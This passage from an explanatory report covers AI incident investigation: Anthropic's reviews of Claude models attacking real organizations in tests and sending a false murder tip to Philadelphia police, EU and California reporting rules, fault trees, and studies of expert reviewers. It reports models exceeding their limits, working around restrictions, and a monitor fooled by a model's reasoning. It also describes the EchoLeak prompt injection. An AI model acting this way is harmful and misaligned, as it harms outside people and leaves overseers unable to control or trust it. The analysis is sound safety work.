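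Reruns gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognized its target as a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized. A third model, which Anthropic had not released, had originally stopped its attack after realizing that the target was real. It kept going in most of the reruns, so a reviewer who had only the original log would have overestimated how reliably it stops.

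Anthropic still thinks none of these incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. The open connection and the models' behavior were both necessary for the incidents, but in July the company had identified only the open connection.

A separate test showed why fixing the connection would not be enough. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a cybersecurity exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

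Anthropic could not find a single root cause in the model's training. When it recreated part of the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so their results may not carry over to a real system.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

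Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes milder cases. Claude got around restrictions on real websites and submitted sensitive forms that it should not have submitted. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

The best-known case began on July 18, when Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found that it had been marked as spam and never reached investigators.

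Anthropic attributed most of the October cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given. The term is a useful description, but it doesn't explain why the model behaves that way. It also seems to fit the false tip poorly, since nothing was stopping the model from finishing its task. The model had been free to invent the task, and a rule against submitting forms to the police might have been enough to prevent the tip.

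The company also considered unclear instructions as a cause. According to a summary of the review on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thought it might have avoided some failures by stating the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Unclear instructions are the easiest cause to fix, but people give AI systems vague tasks every day, so Anthropic sensibly also wanted better training and software that blocks harmful actions.

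Anthropic judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact". The false tip's minimal impact depended on a spam filter that Anthropic did not control. On a website without one, the same action could have wasted detectives' time or given a family false hope. A reviewer deciding how strongly to react should consider what the model would do on many such websites, as well as what happened on this one.

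The delay was a separate failure. The police heard about the tip 81 days after the model sent it, and Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reported that they were angry about waiting months. Anthropic found the new cases during a review that had begun in July. Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing on a Ukrainian news site in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, took this to show how little the company knew about its models' behavior in real time. To shorten such a delay, a company needs monitoring that catches these actions when they happen and someone responsible for telling the people affected, rather than better instructions.

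Anthropic had already begun to improve its monitoring. In August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described software that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gains internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In October, the company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring were adequate. It also said it was changing Claude's training.

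Turning off the internet was a strong reaction to cases with so little actual harm. It directly addressed the risk these tests posed to outsiders, because a model with no connection cannot send anyone a false tip. But it does not help customers who let Claude use the web, and an evaluation without live access may reveal less about how the model behaves when it has that access. Changing the training could help both in tests and in customers' use, if it works.

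### Access and incentives

A company's main advantage in reviewing its own failure is access. For its September assessment, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed, and the company found four incidents of that severity. An outsider who heard about those incidents could not have known how rare they were. An outsider also could not have rerun an unreleased model or known that OpenAI's testers had felt uneasy. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their own records but could not have discovered who sent it.

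A company with access to its transcripts can still miss incidents. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident from January 2026. Staff found that incident's transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. Willison (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had started looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. A company that doesn't look for incidents has less to disclose, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* noted that reporting duties begin only once a company knows about an incident.

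Reviewers inside a company can also adopt the explanation given by the system they are reviewing. Anthropic tested a monitor that checks a model's reasoning for reckless behavior and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. Anthropic's staff had reached much the same conclusion in July. Even after Anthropic corrected that conclusion, The Next Web wrote that the environment had accidentally misled the model "and the model believed it".

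The main argument against companies reviewing their own failures is their incentives. A company can promise a quick repair if it blames its test settings, but may have to delay a product if it blames its model. Both OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the less damaging account. OpenAI did not mention the overruled testers, and Anthropic emphasized a misunderstanding with a partner. But both companies also published those accounts quickly, and Anthropic says that haste limited its early analysis. Self-interest and haste both tend to produce an incomplete first account, so we can't tell from these two examples which mattered more.

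In both cases, the company itself published the more damaging version. This is some evidence in favor of self-review, but outsiders cannot read the reviews that companies keep private, and the published ones may be unusually candid.

The company also decides what readers can check. Anthropic left out the names of the organizations in its October review, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the names, readers can't ask the organizations whether they agree that the impact was minimal. The Philadelphia police spoke publicly, and the delay became a much bigger part of the story.

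Outsiders may think of measurements that a company has not made. Cheng points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, turned out to be very good at controlling what its reasoning shows. People didn't know this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet. That ability could make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its shortcuts, even without an accidental penalty.

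Anthropic has tried to combine its own access with outside judgment. It published the full Mythos 5 transcript for others to analyze, and it released its assessment of the UK institute's test alongside an independent report. It also signed an agreement that lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. METR can therefore check whether Anthropic chose the right incidents to investigate and whether it explained them correctly. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs, but an extension requires the company's consent.

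## Rules and methods for establishing the cause of an AI incident

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could decide what to publish about their failures, but laws in the European Union and California require AI companies to report some failures to the authorities. Under most of these rules, the duty to report depends on a causal link between the AI system and the harm, which the company is usually the first to assess.

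### What the European rules require

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to a national authority. High-risk systems include those that help decide whom to hire or who gets a loan, and the provider is usually the company that developed the system.

*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a "reasonable likelihood" of one. It must report within 15 days of learning of the incident at the latest. If someone has died, a suspected link is enough and the limit is 10 days. The limit is two days for a widespread breach of laws that protect individuals, or for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete.

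The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An update that removes a fault can also make the failure impossible to reproduce.

The European Commission published draft guidance on these duties in September 2025. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), the Commission considers an indirect causal link enough to require a report. For example, a provider would have to report a wrong medical analysis that caused harm only after a doctor acted on it. The same reasoning would cover a high-risk control-room tool that caused harm by making operators inattentive.

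Article 73 does not yet apply. The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same dates for incident reporting in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which still list the Commission's guidance as a draft.

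A system already on the market when the rules start to apply will fall under them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The provider of an old, unchanged hiring system for private companies might therefore never have to report harm the system causes.

Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could do large-scale harm, have separate duties. They must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. These duties began in August 2025, and according to the National Law Review, the 2026 changes did not delay them.

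A code of practice sets out how these providers can comply. Its third draft, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell et al., 2025), asked them to report the chain of events that led to an incident, as far as they could reconstruct it. It also asked for a root cause analysis, covering the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs. When that paper was written, the EU had not explained how to carry out such an analysis or what information to base it on.

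### California's rules

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident," according to Sidhu and colleagues. Three of them involve actual harm: death or injury from unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes.

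The fourth kind requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring out such behavior does not count. New York has adopted California's definition in its law.

| Rule | Link between the AI and harm that triggers a report | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
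| EU Article 73, most serious incidents | Established or reasonably likely | 15 days |
| EU Article 73, deaths | Suspected | 10 days |
| California, first three kinds | Actual harm from the listed event | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| California, deception of the developer | No harm needed, only a materially higher catastrophic risk | Same as above |

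California's fourth category lets the authorities learn about a dangerous model before it hurts anyone. But the category is narrow, and the EU definition of a serious incident excludes near misses. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police would probably not qualify under either law.

### How a causal threshold can hide a failure

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms. The 15-day limit for reporting such an incident should stop a provider from delaying by prolonging its investigation. But a provider that blames the operators could argue that its system did not lead to the harm, so there was no serious incident and the 15 days never began.

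In the original control room, harm occurs on 0.92% of shifts with the tool and 0.38% of shifts without it. If the tool never makes an operator more attentive, 59% of the harmful shifts with the tool would have been harmless without it (0.54 of the 0.92 percentage points). A provider that understood this would see a reasonable likelihood of a causal link in nearly every case where the operator was inattentive. A provider that honestly believed attention depended only on the operator would find no link and report nothing, so the authority would never see the records that could prove the provider wrong.

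A weaker effect could go unreported even if the provider had the right causal model. Suppose the tool makes operators inattentive on only 20% of shifts. The rate of harm is then 0.56%, and the tool causes the harm on about a third of the harmful shifts. The Act gives no figure for "reasonable likelihood". A provider that took the phrase to mean "more likely than not" could decide that most of these cases did not meet the threshold.

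The law offers some protection against this. A provider that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For deaths, the Act also mentions suspicion by the deployer, the organization that uses the system, so a hospital's doubts could matter even if the provider did not share them. But Latham & Watkins warn that reports often lead to further action by the authorities, including product recalls. Given that risk, the fine deters a provider from staying silent only if the provider expects someone else to discover the link.

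The 2026 regulation lets the AI Office order some companies to give access to their AI systems and keep relevant data. This applies mainly when the same corporate group makes both a system and the general-purpose model behind it, or when the system is part of a very large online platform. This power could help an investigator test a company's explanation, but the AI Office first needs a reason to investigate.

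### The case for keeping a threshold

Without any threshold, the authorities could receive more reports than they could usefully read. Suppose hospitals use an AI system to help treat a million patients a year. Of these, 10,000 suffer serious harm, mostly from their illnesses, and the system causes the harm in 100 cases. If the provider reported all 10,000 cases, only one report in 100 would concern harm the system caused.

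Now suppose the provider screens the cases first. It reports 80 of the 100 that the system caused, and mistakenly reports 5% of the rest. The authority receives 575 reports, 14% of which concern harm caused by the system. It misses the other 20 cases that the system caused, but it can examine the reports it receives much more carefully.

This is a good argument for screening if the provider knows what to look for. A provider that doesn't realize how its system does harm could screen out all 100 cases. An authority could guard against this by having outsiders review a random sample of unreported cases. If the provider had reported nothing, a sample of 200 would have an 87% chance of including at least one case that the system caused, though the reviewers might not recognize it.

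Authorities can also limit reports by severity. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the Commission's draft would count a breach of fundamental rights only if it interfered with those rights significantly and on a large scale, a threshold meant to prevent an excessive number of reports. Providers need to understand less about causes to apply a severity threshold, because people can often see how bad a harm is before they know what caused it. But many small harms can add up to a serious one, and Sidhu and colleagues note that some researchers want companies to report every incident for this reason.

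Shorter first reports would reduce the burden without excluding so many cases. Sidhu and colleagues suggest initially asking the company only for facts it can reasonably provide, such as which system was involved, how people were using it and what might have gone wrong. The company would mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown and add details later if necessary.

The form's wording could also affect which causes a company considers. A Commission template includes the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?" The provider of the control-room tool could truthfully answer that nothing had gone wrong with the system. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, has proposed a form that lists possible causes, including human error and overreliance on AI. The word "overreliance" might prompt the provider to ask why the operator had stopped watching.

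### Sorting the causes of an agent's failure

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts causes into three groups, including system factors and contextual factors. System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data, training methods, standing instructions and scaffolding (the ordinary software that connects the model to users and tools). Contextual factors are the conditions the agent works in, including its task, its tools and the information it receives.

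The third group, cognitive errors, describes what the agent did wrong. It may have overlooked or misunderstood something, made a bad decision, or carried out a good decision badly. Ezell and colleagues use these terms to classify observable behavior and do not assume that an AI system thinks like a person. Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they result from system and contextual factors.

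One of their examples is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that an attacker could get Copilot to reveal private information by sending an email with hidden instructions, without the user doing anything. They reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it.

The system factor was that Copilot's scaffolding failed to filter out the malicious instructions or stop the private information from leaving. The contextual factor was that an outsider could put text into an inbox that Copilot read. The cognitive error may have been that Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for a request from the user, or that it recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway.

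Public information does not show which of these happened, and the remedy depends on the answer. If Copilot failed to identify who had written the instructions, Microsoft could mark untrusted text more clearly. If Copilot identified the source and still complied, it would need a stronger tendency to refuse. To determine the cause, investigators would need the email, the prompts that passed between Copilot's components, its outputs and any written reasoning. They could not assume that the reasoning was accurate, as Anthropic learned from its first explanation of Claude's attacks on real organizations. They would also need the history of Microsoft's defenses to judge whether the fix was adequate.

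The framework discourages investigators from stopping at the last error. "Copilot misunderstood the email" is as incomplete an explanation as "the operator was inattentive". But the framework has no clear place for the attention of human supervisors or a company's staffing decisions. An investigator who used only these three groups could thoroughly describe the software in the Tempe crash but leave out Uber's decision to remove the second employee. Sidhu and colleagues recommend also keeping records of a company's oversight, approvals and safeguards, which would help fill this gap.

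### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a harmful event back to the failures that could produce it. An "and" gate means that every failure below it must occur, while an "or" gate means that any one is enough.

For an attack like EchoLeak, the top of the tree would be "private information leaves the company". An "and" gate below it would join three failures: the input filter misses the malicious email, the model follows the email's instructions, and the output filter misses the leak. An "or" gate under the second failure would join the two possible cognitive errors.

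Suppose attackers send 10,000 such emails. The input filter misses 10% of them. The model mistakes 15% of those for the user's request and knowingly obeys another 5%. The output filter misses half of the resulting leaks. The expected number of leaks is then

10,000 × 0.10 × (0.15 + 0.05) × 0.50 = 100.

Preventing the first kind of cognitive error would leave 25 leaks, while preventing the second would leave 75. Investigators can therefore use the tree to compare remedies as well as to list what went wrong.

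The calculation assumes that emails that get past the filter are no more likely than others to fool the model. In practice, the most cleverly written emails might do both. If the model followed the instructions in 60% of the emails that got through, there would be 300 leaks.

A fault tree can also leave out an effect of the remedy. In the second version of the control room, an engineer who assumed the tool would not change operators' attention would predict that the rate of harm would fall from 0.38% to 0.28%, but it actually rises to 0.52%.

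Sidhu and colleagues describe how, in 2024, the researcher Simon Mylius used language models to analyze incident reports and suggest possible causes to include in fault trees. This could help investigators think of branches they would otherwise omit. Each suggestion is still a hypothesis, and a short news report may not contain the evidence to test it.

### What investigators can learn with different access

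*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes how the available evidence limits an investigation. In its hypothetical example, a financial firm uses another company's AI assistant. Over several weeks, the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and then makes an unauthorized transaction. The cause might be corrupted training data, a false document in the firm's files, malicious instructions in a prompt, a model update or a weak check on transactions.

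| Investigator | Evidence | What the investigator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model's developer (full access) | The model's weights, training data and training records, as well as logs | Whether corrupted training data is linked to the behavior |
| Financial firm (partial access) | Prompts, logs, stored documents and records of the assistant's actions | Whether a document or malicious instruction probably led to the behavior |
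| Outside regulator (no access to the model's internals) | Inputs, outputs and their timing | How the assistant behaves when inputs change, with less certainty about why |

The firm can rerun parts of the incident without the suspicious document. If the bad advice stops, the document probably contributed to it. If the bad advice continues, the firm may suspect the model but can't inspect it. The regulator can try different questions or study a substitute model built to imitate the original, but the substitute may give the same answers for different reasons.

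Investigators also have to act quickly. The text a model was working from may disappear as soon as it finishes a task, and the firm's stored documents may change. A developer can update a model without telling outsiders, who may then test a different version from the one that failed.

Companies may delete records before anyone notices the harm. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored its users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let some customers opt out of storage. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip after 81 days. If the tip had come from an ordinary customer's AI agent, the log might have been deleted by then, and a power to order companies to keep data could not have recovered it.

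Investigators with full access to a model may still be unable to fully explain an incident. Models can respond differently to the same input, and Anthropic could not find a single root cause in its own model's training. Evidence may also lie outside the model. Investigators could examine every weight in the control-room tool without learning that operators had stopped watching. They would need the company's shift records, which an outsider could interpret without access to the model.

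### Why counting incidents does not measure risk

Public databases let researchers study many failures at once. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor draw largely on news articles. The AI Incident Database accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, so a company can't keep a case out by denying that the system was the cause, but the editors can include only cases that somebody has made public.

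The number of incidents in a database depends on how often people use a system, how often a use ends in an incident and how often an incident becomes public:

recorded incidents = uses × incident rate × share made public.

Suppose a database contains 40 incidents involving system A and 10 involving system B. People have used A eight million times and B one million times. Half of A's incidents became public but only a tenth of B's, perhaps because A is more famous. A has therefore had 80 incidents, or 10 per million uses, while B has had 100, or 100 per million uses. B's incident rate is ten times A's, even though the database contains four times as many incidents involving A.

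The same problem affects trends. If the number of recorded incidents doubles in a year, AI systems may have become more dangerous, people may be using them more, or journalists may be paying more attention. Sidhu and colleagues add that researchers have not agreed on how to count repeated failures. For example, a ChatGPT update that made it flatter users reached hundreds of millions of people, and could be counted as one incident or a very large number.

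Even correct incident rates would not measure how much harm the systems caused, because one system may receive harder cases than another, as on the helpline.

News reports often lack the technical details needed to explain an individual failure. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. A database could put both under the same heading, although their causes might need different fixes.

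*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much judgement this kind of classification involves. The team collected 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children, 86% of them from the OECD's monitor. Two members classified each incident by the type of harm and the main way the system, its users or the institutions around it had failed.

Jiao and colleagues compared these judgements on 150 incidents before settling any disagreements. Agreement was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually want more than 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions, so the team treats its findings about failures as provisional.

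Jiao and colleagues found that harm to children occurred more often alongside misuse, poor governance or unsuitable deployment than alongside defects in a model. They present this as an association, not a causal finding. Reporters can see misuse more easily than a defect inside a model, which may explain part of the pattern.

The team's rule of naming one main failure per incident, the one closest to the harm, also affects the results. In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The team classified this as a reliability failure of the system. They also noted that the school did not require a person to confirm the alarm before an armed response, and they thought this explained why an ordinary error had such serious consequences. Someone who read only the totals would count the case as a technical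 failure and might miss the simpler remedy of having a person confirm the alarm first.

Databases are still useful for discovering that a kind of failure can happen and for suggesting what to investigate. To estimate its causes, researchers could add a sample of uneventful uses. In the original control room, a reviewer could pick 100 harmful shifts and 100 uneventful ones at random. The tool would be on in about 71 of the harmful shifts and 50 of the uneventful ones. The odds that the tool was on are about 2.4 times as high for harmful shifts as for uneventful ones, which is close to the true ratio between the rates of harm with and without the tool (0.92% to 0.38%).

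Epidemiologists call this a case-control study. It works here because a lottery decided when the tool was on. It would need far fewer records than a log of every shift, so the effort of collecting data is a weak reason for studying only failures.

### What researchers have tested

Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of the incidents. A company that relied only on its monitors could therefore miss many failures. Sidhu and colleagues also reviewed the public safety policies of 11 AI developers and found that about half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents. What the companies do may differ from these policies.

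There is much less evidence on whether the methods lead to correct explanations. Sidhu and colleagues list open problems, including how to check that a definition of an incident is useful, what purpose reports should serve and what information each stage of reporting should require. They offer their reporting template as a starting point and have not shown that it improves investigations. Ezell and colleagues illustrate their framework with cases but do not compare investigators who use it with investigators who don't. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a process but leave open how to measure the uncertainty of findings that rely on a substitute model.

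Researchers could test these methods by planting faults in an AI system and asking several teams to find them. Some teams would use a framework or a fault tree, while others would get only the records. At least one fault should cause harm by changing how people work, because investigators who concentrate on the software are likely to miss that kind.

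## Whether expert reviewers make the same mistakes

Most experiments on wrong causal models used online participants or students, but the people who review AI incidents are usually engineers, safety staff or officials. Nobody seems to have tested whether these reviewers hold on to a wrong causal model when the data contradict it. The closest evidence comes from studies of doctors, teachers, economists and accident investigators.

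How well the findings apply to expert reviewers depends on how closely their work resembles the experiments. Charles and Kendall gave participants 16 complete rows of data on three variables. A reviewer often has a single event and must decide which variables matter, but she may have months to do it and can ask for more records. Participants in the project task learned after every round whether the project had succeeded, while a reviewer may never learn whether her recommendation prevented anything. Participants earned a little money for good choices, while a reviewer may have an employer who prefers a particular answer. She also knows her field, so she may start with a better causal model than a layperson, or with a wrong one that all her colleagues share.

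Higher stakes and more time would probably not remove the mistakes. In Zurich, tripling the stakes did not help people reject wrong models. Ambuehl and colleagues cite other experiments in which errors of judgement shrank only slightly, if at all, when the stakes rose by orders of magnitude. They add that when psychologists extended single-session studies over days or weeks, the broad results often stayed the same.

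### Doctors and a useless label

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) is the closest test of whether expertise helps. Its participants, who said they were practicing doctors, did a task that anonymous internet users had done badly. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labeled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

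The labels meant nothing. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, the drug was useless, and 70% recovered either way. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100:

| Experiment | AI's label | Share of patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works (105 doctors) | Highly sensitive | 89% | 70 | 50 |
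| Drug works (105 doctors) | Barely sensitive | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| Drug is useless (118 doctors) | Highly sensitive | 78% | 68 | 0 |
| Drug is useless (118 doctors) | Barely sensitive | 37% | 47 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the doctors' own choices made the labels look accurate. Because they gave the drug to fewer of the "barely sensitive" patients, about 48% of that group would recover, compared with 65% of the other. A doctor who compared the two groups would conclude that the label was right. She would have to compare only treated patients to find that the label made no difference. The mistake also harmed patients, since treating ten fewer people in the "barely sensitive" group meant about five fewer recoveries.

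That explanation doesn't work for the useless drug, because both groups recovered equally often. The doctors may have counted the patients who recovered after treatment, about 16 in one group and 8 in the other, without asking how many would have recovered anyway. Their ratings for the "highly sensitive" group were close to 70 in both experiments, which is also the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Lay people made a similar mistake when they credited a useless medicine with an 80% recovery rate.

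The doctors had some excuse for trusting the labels. Spiegler's result that an unnecessary arrow does little damage assumes unlimited data, and each doctor had 60 patients. In the first experiment, a typical doctor treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. Recovery rates in groups that small could easily differ by 25 percentage points by chance, so a doctor who assumed that someone had validated the AI system could reasonably keep some faith in it. The mistake about the useless drug is harder to excuse. About 35 treated and 25 untreated patients recovered at the same rate, which gave a doctor enough evidence to reject a large benefit, at least if she understood "effectiveness" as the difference the drug made.

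Vinas and colleagues did not test doctors and lay people side by side, so they cannot say whether doctors did better. They also chose an invented disease so that medical knowledge would not help. With a real disease, doctors who knew it might have noticed sooner that the labels made no sense.

### Teachers who corrected an AI's marks

The doctors had to learn from a series of outcomes, but the teachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) only had to correct one obvious error. The 1,339 teachers worked in Greek schools and had about 20 years of experience on average. They saw a student's exercise with five answers and a list that marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Someone had already given the exercise 5 out of 10, and the teachers entered the mark they thought it deserved.

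Goulas and colleagues randomly varied two things. They told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system. They also changed the number of correct answers. With four correct answers, the fair mark was 8, so a 5 was too harsh. With one correct answer, the fair mark was 2, so a 5 was too lenient. They measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one:

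| Mark of 5/10 was | Average distance, colleague's mark | Average distance, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The adjustment accounts for the teachers' subjects, counties and backgrounds. After a harsh mark, teachers were 22% further from the fair mark if they thought the harsh mark came from an AI. After a lenient mark, the label made no clear difference. The estimate for lenient marks is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but Goulas and colleagues also compared the two situations directly and found a statistically significant difference.

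The AI label had a small effect compared with the error that remained whether a colleague or an AI had given the mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points from the fair mark. Even with the right answer practically in front of them, teachers removed only slightly more than half of that distance when a colleague had been too harsh, and slightly less than half when an AI had. Part of the remaining distance may not be a mistake, because some teachers may have disagreed that each answer was worth exactly two points, and some may have wanted to be kind to a weak student.

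Confidence with technology did not seem to make teachers less susceptible to the effect of the AI label. The label had a clear effect among those who rated their technological skills highly, those under 51 and those with a postgraduate degree, but not among the others. Goulas and colleagues warn that the differences between these groups are uncertain.

They suggest that teachers let a strict AI's harsh marks stand because they saw it as competent and responsible for its marks. The evidence for this is weak, because teachers gave their opinions of the marker after they had changed the mark, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both situations.

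If the pattern holds elsewhere, people who check an AI system's decisions may accept more wrongful refusals from it than from a human colleague. A bank employee who reviews an AI's loan decisions would then leave too many creditworthy applicants without a loan. Those errors are also hard to discover later, because nobody sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

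There is direct evidence that radiologists use a misspecified model. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, although extra information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of what they had seen themselves.

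Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having pneumonia, and a radiologist's reading of the X-ray raises the probability to 80%. An equally reliable AI system also reports pneumonia. If the two had used separate evidence, the probability would rise to 94%. But if the AI has only picked up the same shadow, the probability stays at 80%. A radiologist who wrongly assumes that their evidence is separate will be too confident when the AI agrees with her. If she also gives the AI half the weight it would deserve as an independent source, she will estimate 89%, so her two mistakes partly cancel out.

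In the clinician's causal graph, the disease affects her reading and the AI's prediction separately, but she has left out the image that both depend on. An incident reviewer would make the same mistake if she counted a company's report and a news article based on it as two independent accounts.

### What economists agree on

Experts may still have better causal models of their own subject than lay people do. In *Subjective Models of the Macroeconomy*, Andre, Pizzinelli and colleagues (2021) compared the beliefs of about 1,100 economic experts and 2,200 American households. They described hypothetical events, such as a rise in the US central bank's interest rate from 2.5% to 3%, and asked both groups to predict unemployment and inflation with and without the event. Everyone received the same figures on the current economy, so differences in the predicted effects should mostly reflect different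 causal models.

| Event | Effect most experts predicted | Experts | Households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil costs $30 a barrel more | Higher inflation | 84% | 71% |
| Oil costs $30 a barrel more | Higher unemployment | 65% | 62% |
| Government spends more on defense | Lower unemployment | 80% | 43% |
| Interest rate rises by half a point | Lower inflation | 67% | 30% |
| Interest rate rises by half a point | Higher unemployment | 72% | 51% |
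| Income tax rises by one point | Higher unemployment | 69% | 55% |

The experts agreed with one another more than the households did, but they still disagreed about how a higher interest rate affects inflation, a central question in their field. While 67% expected it to lower inflation, 22% expected it to raise inflation. Two experts chosen at random would agree on the direction of the effect only about 51% of the time, compared with 43% for two households.

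In later surveys, Andre and colleagues asked people what they had been thinking about. Experts tended to recall textbook mechanisms, such as higher interest rates discouraging spending and investment. Households more often thought of companies passing on their higher borrowing costs to customers. When the researchers drew some households' attention to the effects on spending, those households predicted lower inflation than others did. People's causal models therefore depend partly on what comes to mind, and training changes that.

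The experts' average predictions were close to published estimates for several of the events. This is only moderate evidence that the experts were right, because economists learn their models from the same body of research that produced the estimates, and Andre and colleagues caution against treating the estimates as correct values. AI incident reviewers have no comparable research on how AI systems change their users' behavior, so they may agree even less than economists do, or they may all fall back on a familiar explanation such as human error.

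### Identical care and a worse outcome

Professionals who review harmful incidents often know how bad the outcome was before they judge what people did. Psychologists call it outcome bias when this knowledge influences the judgement too much.

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that changed only the outcome, making temporary injuries permanent and permanent injuries temporary. The anesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

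Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points. The opposite change raised it by 28 points. Injury severity had a statistically significant effect in 15 of the 21 pairs.

A bad outcome can be evidence of bad care. Suppose 20% of patients receive poor care, and permanent injury is three times as likely after poor care as after good care. A reviewer who knows only that a patient was permanently injured should raise her estimate of the chance that the care was poor from 20% to 43%. But these anesthesiologists could read what their colleagues had done. The fuller that description was, the less the outcome should have changed their judgment, so a shift of about 30 points probably includes a good deal of bias.

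Patient safety specialists are also influenced by how an incident turns out. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) showed 212 people three hospital incidents and the findings of an investigation. The participants included 71 healthcare staff and 41 experts in patient safety or incident investigation. The researchers kept the events leading up to each incident the same but varied whether the patient suffered little or no harm, suffered severe harm or died. Participants held the staff slightly more responsible as the outcome got worse, with an average rating of 2.99 out of 5 for little or no harm and 3.25 for a death.

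Participants also chose recommendations from a list that included two punishments. The table gives the share of each group that chose at least one punishment:

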